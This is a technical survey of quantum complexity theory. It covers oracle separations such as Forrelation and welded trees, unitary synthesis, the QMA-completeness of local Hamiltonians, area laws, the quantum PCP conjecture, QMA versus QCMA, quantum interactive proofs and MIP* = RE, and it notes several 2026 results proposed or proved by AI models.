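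To show that the hierarchy cannot solve Forrelation, theorists translate the hierarchy into circuits whose inputs are all 2N values in the black box. "There exists a string" becomes an OR gate with a wire for each string, and "for all strings" becomes an AND gate. A problem in the hierarchy uses a fixed number of alternations, so its circuit has a fixed number of layers, though the number of gates may be exponential in n. These circuits are still powerful, since a single OR gate detects one marked item among N, which takes a quantum computer about √N queries.

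Ran Raz and Avishay Tal proved in 2018 that no such circuit recognizes Forrelation. When f and g are correlated, any one value of f and any one value of g have a correlation of only about 1/√N, or one in a million for n = 40. A circuit's output is a polynomial in its inputs, and correlated pairs affect it through the terms that multiply two inputs. In a circuit with few layers, the sizes of those terms' coefficients add up to at most a polynomial in n, so tiny correlations hardly change the output. To control the longer terms, Raz and Tal built the correlated functions from a random path of very small steps, so that only the two-input terms matter at each step. The quantum algorithm's probability is also a polynomial of two-input terms, but it has N² of them, with coefficients of size N^(−3/2)/2. Those sizes add up to √N/2, which is enough to make up for correlations of 1/√N.

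A machine in the hierarchy can therefore guess the answer with an advantage that is at most exponentially small in n. Put an independent instance of the problem into the black box for every n, and some choice of instances defeats every machine in the hierarchy. (The version that Raz and Tal used has a correlation of about 1/n, which raises the quantum cost to about n queries.)

Using Forrelation, Aaronson and colleagues constructed a black box for which P equals NP while BQP is as powerful as #P counting. They trace such results to a difference between coin flips and amplitudes. A randomized program is a deterministic program with a list of coin flips as an extra input. Many classical proofs fix or search over that list, but a quantum computation has no such list, as Simon had also observed.

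### Black boxes that disagree

None of these separations proves that BQP is larger than BPP without a black box. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that P equals NP for one black box and differs from it for another. BPP and BQP also differ with Simon's box but are equal with a box that solves a PSPACE-complete problem, because an ordinary computer that queries that box can decide everything in PSPACE, and a quantum computer that queries it can do no more.

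Many proofs in complexity theory work by having one machine simulate another, and they remain valid if both machines can query the same oracle. Theorists call such proofs relativizing, and the proof that BQP lies inside PP is an example. A relativizing proof that BPP equals BQP would contradict Simon's theorem, and a relativizing proof that they differ would fail for the PSPACE oracle. A proof either way will therefore need a method that takes account of how a problem is written down.

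In 1992 Deutsch and Jozsa pointed out that treating a program as a black box amounts to assuming that nobody can learn more from reading it than from running it. This seemed obvious to them, but as hard to prove as P ≠ NP. Adi Shamir's 1990 work on the class IP shows how misleading the assumption can be. IP contains the problems whose answers an untrusted prover can establish by answering a coin-flipping verifier's questions. Theorists had found a black box relative to which IP was much smaller than PSPACE, but Shamir proved that the two classes are equal. His proof turns a logical formula into a polynomial, which requires reading the formula.

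Oracle results can mislead even when the black box was not specially built to do so. In 1981, Charles Bennett and John Gill suggested the random oracle hypothesis, which says that whatever holds for almost all random boxes also holds without one. Richard Chang and colleagues disproved it by showing that IP and PSPACE differ for almost every random box, although the two are equal without one.

Black-box results are therefore poor evidence about whether two classes are equal, but much better evidence about which proof methods can settle the question. Aaronson and colleagues point out that nearly all known non-relativizing results come from one source, the algebraic treatment of interactive proofs, so a black-box result still excludes most of the methods a theorist would try. For example, Fortnow and Rogers found a black box relative to which P equals BQP and the polynomial hierarchy is infinite,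 so no relativizing argument can show that a fast simulation of quantum computers would collapse the hierarchy. Aaronson and colleagues add that black-box results are more informative in the quantum case, because it is hard to guess what a computer can extract from queries in superposition.

The other defence is that an artificial problem may have a natural relative, as Simon's did. No such relative has been found for the welded trees problem, which Andrew Childs and colleagues introduced in 2003. The problem uses two binary trees, each with n levels of branching. Each leaf of one tree is linked to two randomly chosen leaves of the other, so that the links form a single cycle. Every junction has a random name. Given a name, the black box returns the names of the neighbouring junctions. The task is to start at the root of one tree and find the root of the other.

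A classical algorithm exploring the graph soon gets stuck. At a typical junction in either tree, two of the three links lead towards the middle, which is forward in the first tree but backward in the second, and the algorithm can't tell from the junctions' names which tree it is in. Childs and colleagues proved that every classical algorithm needs exponentially many queries.

The quantum algorithm lets amplitude spread along the links. If the junctions are grouped into columns by their distance from the starting root, all the junctions in a column have equal amplitude, so one number per column describes the state. A column of 2ʲ junctions has 2ʲ⁺¹ links to the next, which contains 2ʲ⁺¹ junctions, so amplitude passes between them at a rate proportional to 2ʲ⁺¹/√(2ʲ × 2ʲ⁺¹) = √2. The rate is the same in both directions and for every pair of neighbouring columns except the two in the middle,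 where it is 2. Amplitude therefore travels through the trees much like a wave along a string. With n = 50, there are 4.5 × 10¹⁵ junctions but only 102 columns, and the algorithm reaches the far root in polynomial time with a large enough probability to be useful.

The theorem is as secure as Simon's, but no practical problem is known to have this form. One likely reason is that names in a real network usually carry some information about position, and the lower bound requires that they carry none.

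### Unitary synthesis

Experts' expectations about black boxes can also be wrong, as the solution to the unitary synthesis problem showed in October 2026. Kuperberg and Aaronson had asked whether every operation on n qubits becomes easy with the right classical black box, and OpenAI's model proved that it does. *Random-Oracle Unitary Synthesis is Impossible* (Huang, Ramkumar and Wright, 2026) explains that if the answer had been no, some quantum operations would remain hard even in a world where all classical functions are easy. Ordinary complexity theory might then have had no bearing on quantum cryptography, whose security depends on such operations.

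The best evidence for a negative answer had been a theorem by Lombardi, Ma and Wright (2023), in *A one-query lower bound for unitary synthesis and breaking quantum cryptography*, that some operations need more than one query. The best general method, in *Query and Depth Upper Bounds for Quantum Unitaries via Grover Search* (2026), took about 2^(n/2) time. As late as September 2026, *From Bits to Qubits* (2026) listed a negative answer as the conjecture, with the number of queries needed between 2 and about 2^(n/2). The one-query theorem was weaker evidence than it looked because, as Huang and colleagues note, its technique also applies to some operations that two queries can carry out.

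*unitaryQIP = unitaryPSPACE* (He, Ou and Zhao, 2026) explains how OpenAI's construction uses only polynomially many queries. An operation on n qubits is a table of amplitudes with 2ⁿ rows and columns. A standard method reduces it to operations on tables half the size, but needs two at every level, so the number of steps doubles with each level and reaches 2ⁿ − 1. OpenAI's construction needs only one smaller operation per level. It turns a small fraction of the outputs by adjustable angles and feeds them back into the inputs. For each setting of the angles, this leaves an operation on a slightly smaller table. A superposition of settings holds the information that no longer fits, and a decoder restores it. The black box supplies the details of every gate.

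Each level removes at least one part in 16,384(n + 1)² of the table's rows, so about 32,768(n + 1)³ levels are always enough. For ten qubits the bound is 44 million levels, although the table has only about a million entries. The result is about growth rates, and it gives no efficient way to construct the black box. Aaronson noted that an efficient construction could make the result relevant to problems such as decoding the radiation from a black hole.

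The box must also be tailored to the operation. In a paper dated October 6, the day of OpenAI's release, Huang and colleagues proved that producing typical operations with a random box takes at least about 2^(n/2) queries. If an algorithm makes few queries, only about 2ⁿ of the box's bits have much effect on the result, but specifying an arbitrary operation takes about 4ⁿ numbers.

Theorists used the construction within weeks. Sen (2026), *State Synthesis with an NP oracle*, shows that for the easier task of preparing a single quantum state, a box that answers NP questions about the state's amplitudes is enough. Sen conjectures that the same holds for operations, citing OpenAI's result as a main reason. He and colleagues proved that a PSPACE box is enough for every operation that a quantum computer can carry out with polynomial memory. Many quantum cryptographic protocols require pairs of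 states that are easy to prepare and very different, but that no efficient quantum computer can tell apart. Sen and his colleagues used their PSPACE result to show that a proof that such pairs exist would also prove that BQP is smaller than PSPACE.

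## QMA and the energy of quantum matter

QMA, the quantum version of NP, lies between BQP and PSPACE. Its best-known complete problem, which comes from physics, is to find the lowest possible energy of a system of interacting particles. Physicists had been calculating approximate answers for decades when Alexei Kitaev proved, in the late 1990s, that the general problem is as hard as any in QMA.

### Proofs made of qubits

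A problem is in QMA if a quantum computer, called the verifier, can check proposed proofs in polynomial time, where a proof is a state of polynomially many qubits. If the answer is yes, the verifier accepts at least one state with probability at least 2/3 (completeness). If the answer is no, it accepts every state with probability at most 1/3 (soundness).

Repeating the verifier's check exponentially reduces both the chance of rejecting a valid proof and the chance of accepting an invalid one. A 2025 method brings the chance of accepting a valid proof doubly exponentially close to 1. Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen proved in *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA* (2026) that no method can do better if it treats the verifier as a black box.

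A Hamiltonian assigns an energy to every state of a physical system. In the local Hamiltonian problem, the Hamiltonian is a sum of terms that each involve at most k particles. The task is to decide whether its lowest energy is below a threshold a or above a higher threshold b, given that one of these is true. The gap between a and b may shrink as the system grows, but only polynomially.

This problem is in QMA because the prover can send copies of the ground state, the state of lowest energy. The verifier picks a term at random and measures its energy, which involves only k qubits. The average result is proportional to the total energy, so enough repetitions distinguish the two cases. Satisfiability is a special case in which each clause has a term that adds one unit of energy when the clause is violated.

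### Kitaev's construction

Kitaev had to convert every verifier, a circuit of T gates, into a Hamiltonian whose lowest energy is small exactly when some proof would convince the verifier. For NP, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin had written out the computer's memory after every step and used small clauses to check that each recorded state follows from the one before.

Line-by-line checking fails for entangled qubits because small local checks could miss a wrong step. For example, if two qubits are in an equal superposition of 00 and 11, flipping the sign of the 11 amplitude produces a completely different state, but no measurement of either qubit alone can detect the change.

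Kitaev instead put all the steps into one superposition, adapting an idea from Feynman's 1985 design for a quantum computer. A second register serves as a clock, and the history state is

1/√(T + 1) × the sum over t from 0 to T of (the qubits after t gates, with the clock at t).

The Hamiltonian has four kinds of terms:

- **Start.** When the clock is at 0, each work qubit that is not 0 costs one unit of energy. The qubits that hold the proof are free.
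- **Steps.** For each t, the cost is half the squared length of the difference between the piece at time t and the result of applying gate t to the piece at time t − 1.
- **End.** When the clock is at T, an output of "reject" costs one unit.
- **Clock.** The clock has T qubits and represents time t by t ones followed by zeros. Any 0 directly followed by a 1 costs one unit.

Three neighbouring clock qubits are enough to identify a step, and a gate acts on at most two others, so no term involves more than five qubits.

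For example, one circuit takes no proof and applies two Hadamard gates to a qubit that starts at 0. Its history state pairs the clock readings 00, 10 and 11 with the qubit states 0, an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and 0 again, each pair with weight 1/3. If the verifier accepts a final 0, the history state violates no term, so the lowest energy is 0.

Suppose the verifier accepts only an output of 1, which this circuit never produces. A prover can try to hide the rejection in several ways.

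| State | Cost of wrong steps | Cost of rejection | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True history | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| History with the last piece changed to 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| History that fades out, with weights 62%, 33% and 4.5% | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.134 |

The fading history has the lowest possible energy, 1 − √3/2. For any circuit of T gates that rejects every proof with certainty, the minimum energy is 1 − cos(π/(2T + 2)), or about 1.2/T² for large T. With 1,000 gates, it is about 1.2 millionths.

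The minimum energy falls as the history gets longer because the amplitudes of its pieces can decrease more gradually. These amplitudes are about 1/√T and can drop to nearly zero in T steps of about 1/T^1.5 each. Each step adds energy proportional to the square of the change, or about 1/T³, so T steps add about 1/T².

Kitaev's general bound, which is of order 1/T³, also covers verifiers that make errors. If the verifier accepts a valid proof with error ε, the history state has energy ε/(T + 1). Repetition can make ε exponentially small before the conversion, so the energies in the two cases still differ by at least an inverse polynomial in T. This completes the proof that the local Hamiltonian problem is QMA-complete. Aharonov and colleagues later used history states to show that adiabatic computers can simulate circuits.

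### From five particles to a line

Few forces in nature act on five particles at once. In 2003, Julia Kempe and Oded Regev reduced the number to three, and with Kitaev they soon reduced it to two. One method replaces a three-particle term with pair interactions that involve an extra particle. A strong force holds this particle in place, and its slight responses to the other three have the combined effect of the original term. Two is the minimum, because without interactions each particle settles into its own lowest state. (Satisfiability with two variables per clause is easy, but the energy problem corresponds to minimizing the number of violated clauses, which is hard even then.)

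Roberto Oliveira and Barbara Terhal proved that the problem remains QMA-complete for qubits that interact only with their neighbours on a square grid. Stephen Piddock and Ashley Montanaro showed the same for parts of a triangular grid where all interactions are of the same kind and only their strengths vary. *On The Complexity of Redundancy-Free Quantum Hamiltonians* (2026) builds a new hardness proof on their theorem.

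Dorit Aharonov, Daniel Gottesman, Sandy Irani and Kempe proved that estimating the lowest energy of a line of quantum particles with 12 states each is QMA-complete. The problem had seemed likely to be easy because the classical version is easy. A program can move along a line of classical 12-state particles and record the lowest energy so far for each state of the current particle, which takes 144 comparisons per link. In the proof, a separate clock would be too far from most of the gates, so they used the extra states to mark where on the line the computation is active, and the pattern of marks acts as the clock.

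How hard it is to compute a system's lowest energy also depends on the type of interaction. *A complexity phase transition at the EPR Hamiltonian* (2026) classifies two-qubit interactions by 20 orderings of their energy levels. Some give QMA-complete problems, while others give problems in P because an unentangled state has the lowest energy.

### Electrons and density functional theory

These theorems limit every general method for finding ground states, including density functional theory, the standard way to calculate the properties of molecules and materials. A state of many electrons has exponentially many amplitudes, but the theory uses only the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point in space. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the ground-state energy is the minimum, over all densities, of a sum of two quantities. The first is the energy of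 the density in the field of the nuclei, which is easy to compute. The second, the universal functional, is the same for every molecule, but chemists have no practical formula for it, so they approximate it.

Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that an efficient program for the universal functional of density functional theory would make every problem in QMA easy. The remaining minimization is convex, so it has no false minima and a standard method could finish the calculation. Unless QMA is much weaker than theorists believe, neither ordinary nor quantum computers can evaluate the functional efficiently for all densities.

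Schuch and Verstraete's hard cases needed a magnetic field set separately at every site, which no ordinary molecule has. O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues removed the field in *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) by encoding the problem in the choice of orbitals, the finite list of functions that a calculation uses to describe the electrons. Their result left open whether the hardness came from the molecule or from the choice of orbitals.

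The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that computing Coulomb energies in continuous space is QMA-hard, so the hardness does not depend on orbitals. According to *Quantum algorithm for weakly correlated molecular electronic ground states with sub-quintic scaling* (2026), this hardness requires arbitrary arrangements of nuclei, and restricted arrangements can be easier. The same paper gives an efficient quantum algorithm for molecules whose electrons are correlated weakly enough that a standard approximation is a good starting point.

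### Hard cases and ordinary materials

QMA-hardness means that no efficient method works for every system unless every problem in QMA is easy. The proofs construct systems whose interactions encode a computation, while a typical crystal repeats one simple pattern. *Towards Analyzing Formic Acid Using Classical and Quantum Methods* (2026) raises the question of why we should expect nature to solve QMA-complete problems. We have no reason to expect this. A quantum computer could simulate the cooling of a system, so if quantum computers cannot find the system's ground state in a reasonable time, cooling should not reliably find it either. Glass, for example, can stay far from its lowest-energy arrangement for centuries.

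Chemists often have information that the general problem doesn't include, such as a good guess at the ground state. A quantum computer can let this state evolve and read the energy from the rate at which its amplitudes rotate. The probability that the result is the lowest energy equals the squared overlap between the guess and the ground state. If that probability is 10%, the lowest of 50 results is the ground-state energy 99.5% of the time. Kammerlander and colleagues point out that such a starting state makes the calculation efficient, although finding one can be hard.

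*The Complexity of Single-Interaction Hamiltonians* (2026) explains that estimating the ground-state energy is BQP-complete when a good guess at the ground state is provided, even if the squared overlap between the guess and the true state is nearly 1. Quantum computers should therefore have an advantage over ordinary computers for some systems whose ground states are almost known.

Researchers sometimes draw stronger conclusions from the hardness theorems than the theorems justify. *Position* (2026) cites them in an argument that quantum chemistry will inevitably move to machine learning. But a trained model is also an algorithm, so the theorems limit it too. If it works well on real molecules, that is because those molecules are easier than the worst cases, and other methods can also benefit from this.

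### Area laws

Many materials are easier partly because their ground states contain little entanglement. Entanglement entropy measures how strongly a region is entangled with its surroundings. In a typical random state, it grows with the region's volume. Under an area law, it grows only with the size of the region's boundary. For example, a square block of 100 × 100 qubits in a larger grid has 10,000 qubits and 400 links to the outside. Doubling the block's side quadruples the number of qubits but only doubles the number of links.

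Physicists expect area laws for systems with an energy gap, in which moving from the ground state to any other energy level takes at least a fixed amount of energy, however large the system is. Matthew Hastings proved this for lines of particles in 2007. Zeph Landau, Umesh Vazirani and Thomas Vidick then found a polynomial-time classical algorithm for the ground states of lines with a gap. The algorithm does not contradict the hardness result for lines, because the gap in the hard cases shrinks as the line gets longer.

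OpenAI's October 2026 release included a proof of an area law for two-dimensional grids. According to Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, the theorem applies to systems with a single ground state, an energy gap, and short-range interactions of limited strength. The entropy of every region is then at most a constant times the number of links that cross its boundary, though the proof gives no value for the constant. Earlier proofs required the ground state to minimize every energy term separately, but the new theorem allows terms to conflict.

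A companion theorem shows that a network of tables, one per site, can closely approximate the ground state of an L × L grid, with table sizes that grow only polynomially with L. By comparison, writing out the full state of a 100 × 100 grid takes 2^10,000 amplitudes. But a short description may still be hard to find. For example, a grid of classical magnets has an unentangled ground state, and finding it can be NP-hard.

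Proving that a particular material has a gap can be difficult too. In 1983 Duncan Haldane predicted one for magnetic chains of spin-one particles, which have three states each. The October release proved it for rings with an even number of particles, at least 60. According to Xie, the proof guarantees a gap of at least about 0.0005 times the interaction strength, while numerical calculations give 0.41.

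Whether the area law holds also depends on how one measures entanglement. Rényi entropies are a family of measures with a parameter α, and those with α below 1 give more weight to the many small contributions to entanglement. *The Rényi area law conjecture is false below α=1 in high dimensions* (2026) shows that the law can fail for these measures.

### The quantum PCP conjecture

Kitaev's theorem applies to very accurate energy estimates. If a Hamiltonian has a million terms, each contributing between 0 and 1 to the energy, the hard problem may be to distinguish an energy of 0 from a tiny fraction of one unit. The quantum PCP conjecture is that a rough estimate is also hard, such as distinguishing 0 from 10,000. More precisely, the conjecture is that the local Hamiltonian problem remains QMA-hard when the gap between the thresholds is a constant fraction of the number of terms. An equivalent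 conjecture is that a verifier can check suitably written quantum proofs by reading only a constant number of qubits.

The quantum PCP conjecture is named after the PCP theorem of the early 1990s, which proved the corresponding result for NP. If the conjecture is true and QMA is larger than NP, then in some systems every state with energy below a constant fraction of the maximum is too complicated to prepare using a circuit with a fixed number of layers. Otherwise, the prover could describe a low-energy state by giving such a circuit, and an ordinary computer could check its energy, which would put the problem in NP. For example, with three layers of two-qubit gates, the energy of a two-qubit term depends on at most 16 qubits at the start of the circuit, which are easy to simulate.

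Michael Freedman and Matthew Hastings conjectured that some quantum systems have no low-energy states that a circuit with few layers can prepare. Anurag Anshu, Nikolas Breuckmann and Chinmay Nirkhe proved this in 2022, and the result is called the NLTS ("no low-energy trivial states") theorem. They built the system from a quantum error-correcting code, with one energy term for each of the code's checks. Measuring a low-energy state of this system gives bit strings in widely separated clusters. By the uncertainty principle, at least one of two ways of measuring must spread the results over distant clusters, which a circuit with few layers cannot do.

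Sun and Vidick (2026) write in *Quantum Interactive Oracle Proofs* that the theorem has strengthened confidence in the quantum PCP conjecture. The theorem is still far from proving the conjecture. The lowest energy of the code's Hamiltonian is known to be 0, so computing it is trivial even though the low-energy states are complicated.

The quantum PCP conjecture was still open in late 2026. The main obstacle is that quantum states cannot be copied. A classical proof of the PCP theorem can amplify a small fraction of violated constraints by grouping variables into larger ones, so that each check covers many original constraints. Each variable is then copied into many groups, and further checks ensure that the copies agree. This comparison can fail for an entangled state, because a small part of the state may contain almost no information about the whole.

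In October 2026, Bafna, Nguyen and Zhang's *Gap Amplification for Local Hamiltonians with Combinatorial Soundness* gave a method that copies classical information instead of the quantum proof. Many parties hold shares of the proof and jointly compute which terms of the Hamiltonian it violates. They copy only the list of violations. The whole protocol is then converted into a new Hamiltonian with two-particle terms, using a newer construction because the history state is too fragile for this purpose.

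Their procedure raises a low fraction of violated terms to nearly a constant, but a term counts as violated however small the violation is. If a state violates each of a million terms by a billionth of a unit, its total energy is only 0.001, so the theorem does not yet give the large energy gap that the conjecture needs.

Better quantum codes would turn "nearly a constant" into a constant. The codes must be locally testable, meaning that each check reads only a few symbols and a word with many errors fails a proportional share of the checks. Bafna, Li and Nguyen (2026) construct such codes in *Good Quantum Locally Testable Codes from Product Expansion*, assuming an algebraic conjecture. GPT 6 proposed the construction, and the three researchers worked through it and traced its ideas to earlier papers. The model also produced a proof of the conjecture, but they left the proof out because they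 had not checked it.

A proof of the quantum PCP conjecture will need non-black-box methods. *Quantum PCPs* gives oracles relative to which some versions of the conjecture are false. Sun and Vidick have proved a weaker version in which the verifier exchanges several messages with the prover but reads only a constant number of the prover's qubits.

### Quantum proofs against classical ones

In QMA, the prover sends a quantum state to a quantum verifier. QCMA is defined the same way, except that the prover sends a string of ordinary bits. The two classes might be equal, in which case there would be a short classical proof whenever a system's ground-state energy is low, though the proof would not necessarily describe the ground state. Dorit Aharonov and Tomer Naveh asked in 2002 whether the classes differ. In 2007 Aaronson and Kuperberg separated them relative to a black box that performs a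 quantum operation, but left open whether a black box that gives ordinary yes-or-no answers could also separate them.

Bostanci, Haferkamp and colleagues (2025) found such a box in *Separating QMA from QCMA with a classical oracle*. It uses spectral Forrelation, a problem Mark Zhandry had proposed. The box describes two sets of n-bit strings, S and U. The problem is to decide whether some quantum state nearly always gives a string in S when measured directly, and a string in U when measured after a Hadamard gate on every qubit. The original Forrelation problem uses a fixed starting state, but here the prover has to supply a suitable one.

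For two qubits, let S and U both be {00, 11}. An equal superposition of these strings passes both tests with certainty, because the Hadamard gates leave it unchanged. The string 00 alone passes the second test only half the time. If U is {00, 01} instead, no superposition of strings in S passes the second test with probability above 1/2.

A verifier can run both tests on a single copy of the quantum proof. The first test checks only whether the string is in S, without revealing which string it is, so the superposition survives for the second test. To show that no classical proof works, Bostanci and colleagues use the fact that a classical proof can be used repeatedly. They choose sets S for which the answer is yes but would be no if S were replaced by any small part of itself. Suppose a verifier could recognize these cases with t queries and a short classical proof.

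1. Run the verifier with an imitation of S that contains no strings. The correct answer is now no, so the verifier must behave differently than with the real S. By the hybrid argument, its queries must put some weight on members of S.
2. Stop at a random query and measure it. This gives a member of S with probability at least on the order of 1/t².
3. Add this string to the imitation and run the verifier again with the same proof. The correct answer is still no, so another measurement has a similar chance of finding a new member.
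4. Repeat until there are many members. A program without the proof could guess all its bits at the start, and for a long enough list this costs little compared with the difficulty of finding the members.

The resulting program would find many members of S by querying only U. Bostanci and colleagues used mathematics that physicists developed for identical particles to prove that this program would succeed more often than is possible. The argument does not apply to quantum proofs, because the measurement in step 2 disturbs the proof and the prover supplies only one copy.

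The paper won a best paper award at STOC 2026. In the Allen School (2026) announcement, Nirkhe calls the result strong evidence that quantum proofs can be fundamentally more powerful than classical ones. The result is an oracle separation, so it leaves open whether the classes differ without an oracle.

*Separating Quantum and Classical Advice with Good Codes* (Bostanci, Huang and Vaikuntanathan, 2026) gives a simpler separation based on Yamakawa and Zhandry's code problem. It also settles the black-box version of a related question, whether quantum advice is more powerful than classical advice. A computer can trust advice, but the same advice has to serve for every input of a given length. With the paper's quantum advice, a computer needs only one query to the black box, while even polynomially many quantum queries are not enough with classical advice of polynomial length.

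## Entangled provers and MIP* = RE

In QMA the prover sends a single message, and the verifier cannot ask about it. Interactive proofs, which theorists introduced for ordinary computers in 1985, let the verifier ask questions. The verifier runs in polynomial time and may flip coins, while the prover has unlimited computing power and may lie.

"MIP* = RE" (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of what a verifier gains by asking questions. A prover wants to show that two networks differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for every such pair. But the verifier can secretly pick one of the networks, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, the prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing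 right 20 times in a row.

### Catching a lie with polynomials

The proof of Shamir's theorem that IP equals PSPACE uses formulas in which "there exists" and "for all" can alternate any number of times. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. The verifier first turns the formula into arithmetic. "For all x" becomes the product of the formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1. "There exists x" combines these two values, u and v, into u + v − uv, which is 1 if either of them is 1.

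One example is the false statement "there is a bit y that differs from every bit x". The expression x + y − 2xy is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. The verifier computes modulo a prime, say 101, so that x and y can take 101 values instead of two.

1. Eliminating x gives y × (1 − y), or y − y². This is 0 at y = 0 and y = 1, so the whole statement has the value 0. A prover who says it is 1 must send a false polynomial, such as y, whose values 0 and 1 combine to 1.
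2. The verifier picks a random y, say 7. The prover is now committed to the value 7, while the true value is 7 − 49, which is 59 modulo 101.
3. With y fixed at 7, the prover must send a polynomial in x whose values at 0 and 1 multiply to 7. The true polynomial, 7 − 13x, does not do this, so the prover sends 7 − 6x.
4. The verifier picks x = 20. The prover's polynomial gives 89, but the original expression, which the verifier can calculate unaided, gives 50.

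The prover has to keep lying until the verifier can check the answer directly. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a lie turns into a true claim only if the verifier happens to pick one of those points. Longer formulas need extra rounds to keep the degree at two. With T rounds and q possible values, the prover avoids detection with probability at most 2T/q. In the other direction, a computer with polynomial memory can work through every possible conversation one at a time, so IP contains nothing outside PSPACE.

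### Quantum messages

In the class QIP, the prover and a quantum verifier exchange qubits. Watrous showed in 1999 that three messages are enough for every problem in PSPACE. The prover sends a superposition of complete conversations like the one above. A written transcript would prove nothing, because a prover who knows all the random numbers in advance can choose false polynomials to fit them. With a superposition, the verifier can return part of the transcript and test whether the later random numbers are still in a uniform superposition. They would not be if the earlier polynomials depended on them.

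Kitaev and Watrous then reduced every quantum interactive proof to three messages. If the same were possible for ordinary interactive proofs, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

*QIP = PSPACE* (Jain, Ji and colleagues, 2009) proved that quantum messages do not enlarge the class of provable statements. A prover's best chance of convincing the verifier is the solution to an optimization problem over exponentially large matrices. The paper gives an algorithm that approximates this solution in a few rounds of updates, and exponentially many processors could share the work of each round. One computer with polynomial memory can do the same work, though slowly, by recalculating intermediate numbers instead of storing them. *Quantum Proofs* (Vidick and Watrous, 2016) presents a simplification by Xiaodi Wu.

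Three messages give all of QIP, which leaves the four classes listed in *Two-message quantum interactive proofs are in PSPACE* (2009). No messages give BQP, and one gives QMA. The power of two messages remained open until November 2026, when Liu (2026) proved in *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems* that they also give all of PSPACE.

Liu builds a randomized procedure from the rounds of the polynomial protocol. It starts with a random claim of the form "in round t, the polynomial has value v at this point". If the claim matches the prover's polynomial, the procedure replaces it with the claim for the next round. After the last round, it returns to the start with the claim that the formula has value 1. When the formula is true, an honest prover's polynomials turn each correct claim into another correct one, so the output is exactly as random as the starting claims. When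 the formula is false, the return to the start breaks this cycle, and no choice of polynomials makes the output uniform.

To test for uniformity, the verifier prepares entangled pairs of qubits and sends one qubit from each pair to the prover. The qubits it keeps are uniformly random whatever the prover does, and they serve as the procedure's output. The prover must return a matching input, and the verifier runs the procedure backwards to check whether the other qubits return to their starting state. With 1,024 rounds, a false formula guarantees a deviation of only about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so a reliable test takes on the order of 10¹⁵ copies in parallel, which is still a polynomial number.

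Liu used language models at every stage, from exploration to writing. Aaronson (2026) judged in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the theorem would have been among the top complexity results of 2025. By late November 2026, AI systems were settling so many famous problems that Aaronson had almost forgotten the theorem.

### The CHSH game

A verifier can compare the answers of two provers who cannot talk to each other. Suppose the provers claim that a network's points can be split into two groups so that 90% of the links run between the groups. The verifier picks a random link and asks each prover which group one end of the link is in, sometimes asking both about the same end. Naming a point takes few digits, so the network can be exponentially large. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that such questioning works for every problem in NEXP, where proofs may be exponentially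 long.

Provers who share entangled qubits can coordinate in ways that no prior agreement allows. The simplest demonstration is a game based on a 1969 paper by John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. The verifier sends a random bit x to one prover, Alice, and a random bit y to the other, Bob. Each replies with a bit. To win, they must give different answers if x and y are both 1, and the same answer otherwise.

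Without entanglement, Alice and Bob can only agree on a table of answers, a₀ and a₁ for Alice and b₀ and b₁ for Bob. To win every time, they would need a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁. The first three equations force a₁ = b₁, so at least one condition fails and they win at most 75% of the time. Choosing among tables at random cannot raise this maximum.

Now let them share two qubits in an equal superposition of 00 and 11. Each rotates one of the qubits by some angle and measures it. If Alice uses angle α and gets 0, Bob's qubit is left with amplitude cos α for 0 and sin α for 1. If Bob uses angle β, he gets 0 with amplitude cos α cos β + sin α sin β = cos(α − β). Their answers therefore agree with probability cos²(α − β).

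| Questions | Alice's angle | Bob's angle | They must | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, y = 0 | 0° | 22.5° | agree | 85.4% |
| x = 0, y = 1 | 0° | −22.5° | agree | 85.4% |
| x = 1, y = 0 | 45° | 22.5° | agree | 85.4% |
| x = 1, y = 1 | 45° | −22.5° | differ | 85.4% |

Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum strategy does better. Write the answers as +1 and −1, and let A₀, A₁, B₀ and B₁ be the operators for the four measurements. The chance of winning is 1/2 + S/8, where S is the average of A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁. Each operator's square is 1, and Alice's operators commute with Bob's, so multiplying out the squares confirms that

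2√2 − S = (1/√2) × the average of [(A₀ − (B₀ + B₁)/√2)² + (A₁ − (B₀ − B₁)/√2)²].

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so S is at most 2√2, and the chance of winning is at most 1/2 + √2/4, or about 85.4%.

The same equation shows which state the provers share. If they reach the limit, both squares are zero, so A₀ has the same effect on their state as (B₀ + B₁)/√2, and A₁ has the same effect as (B₀ − B₁)/√2. It follows that A₀A₁ = −A₁A₀ on that state. Measuring a qubit directly and measuring it after a Hadamard gate are related in the same way, so Alice's equipment contains a qubit that she measures in these two ways, and Bob's contains a matching one. The two qubits are in the equal superposition of 00 and 11, because that is the only two-qubit state whose results match in both kinds of measurement.

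Theorists call this self-testing, and it tolerates small errors. If the score is within 0.0001 of the limit, each of Alice's operators is within a distance of 0.034 from its counterpart on Bob's side. The verifier learns this from ordinary bits, without trusting or understanding the equipment.

### Games that compress themselves

MIP* is the class of problems that a classical verifier can decide by questioning several provers who share entanglement. Its only known upper bound was RE, which *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) describes as "seemingly silly". RE contains the problems for which a program can confirm every "yes" in finite time, though it may run forever when the answer is "no". The halting problem, whether a given program ever stops, is complete for RE. MIP* lies inside RE because a program can try larger and larger entangled states until it finds a strategy that wins often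 enough.

Tsuyoshi Ito and Thomas Vidick showed in 2012 that MIP* contains NEXP, so the classical method still works when the provers share entanglement. In 2019 Anand Natarajan and John Wright extended this to problems whose proofs are doubly exponentially long. Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Henry Yuen announced in January 2020 that MIP* contains all of RE.

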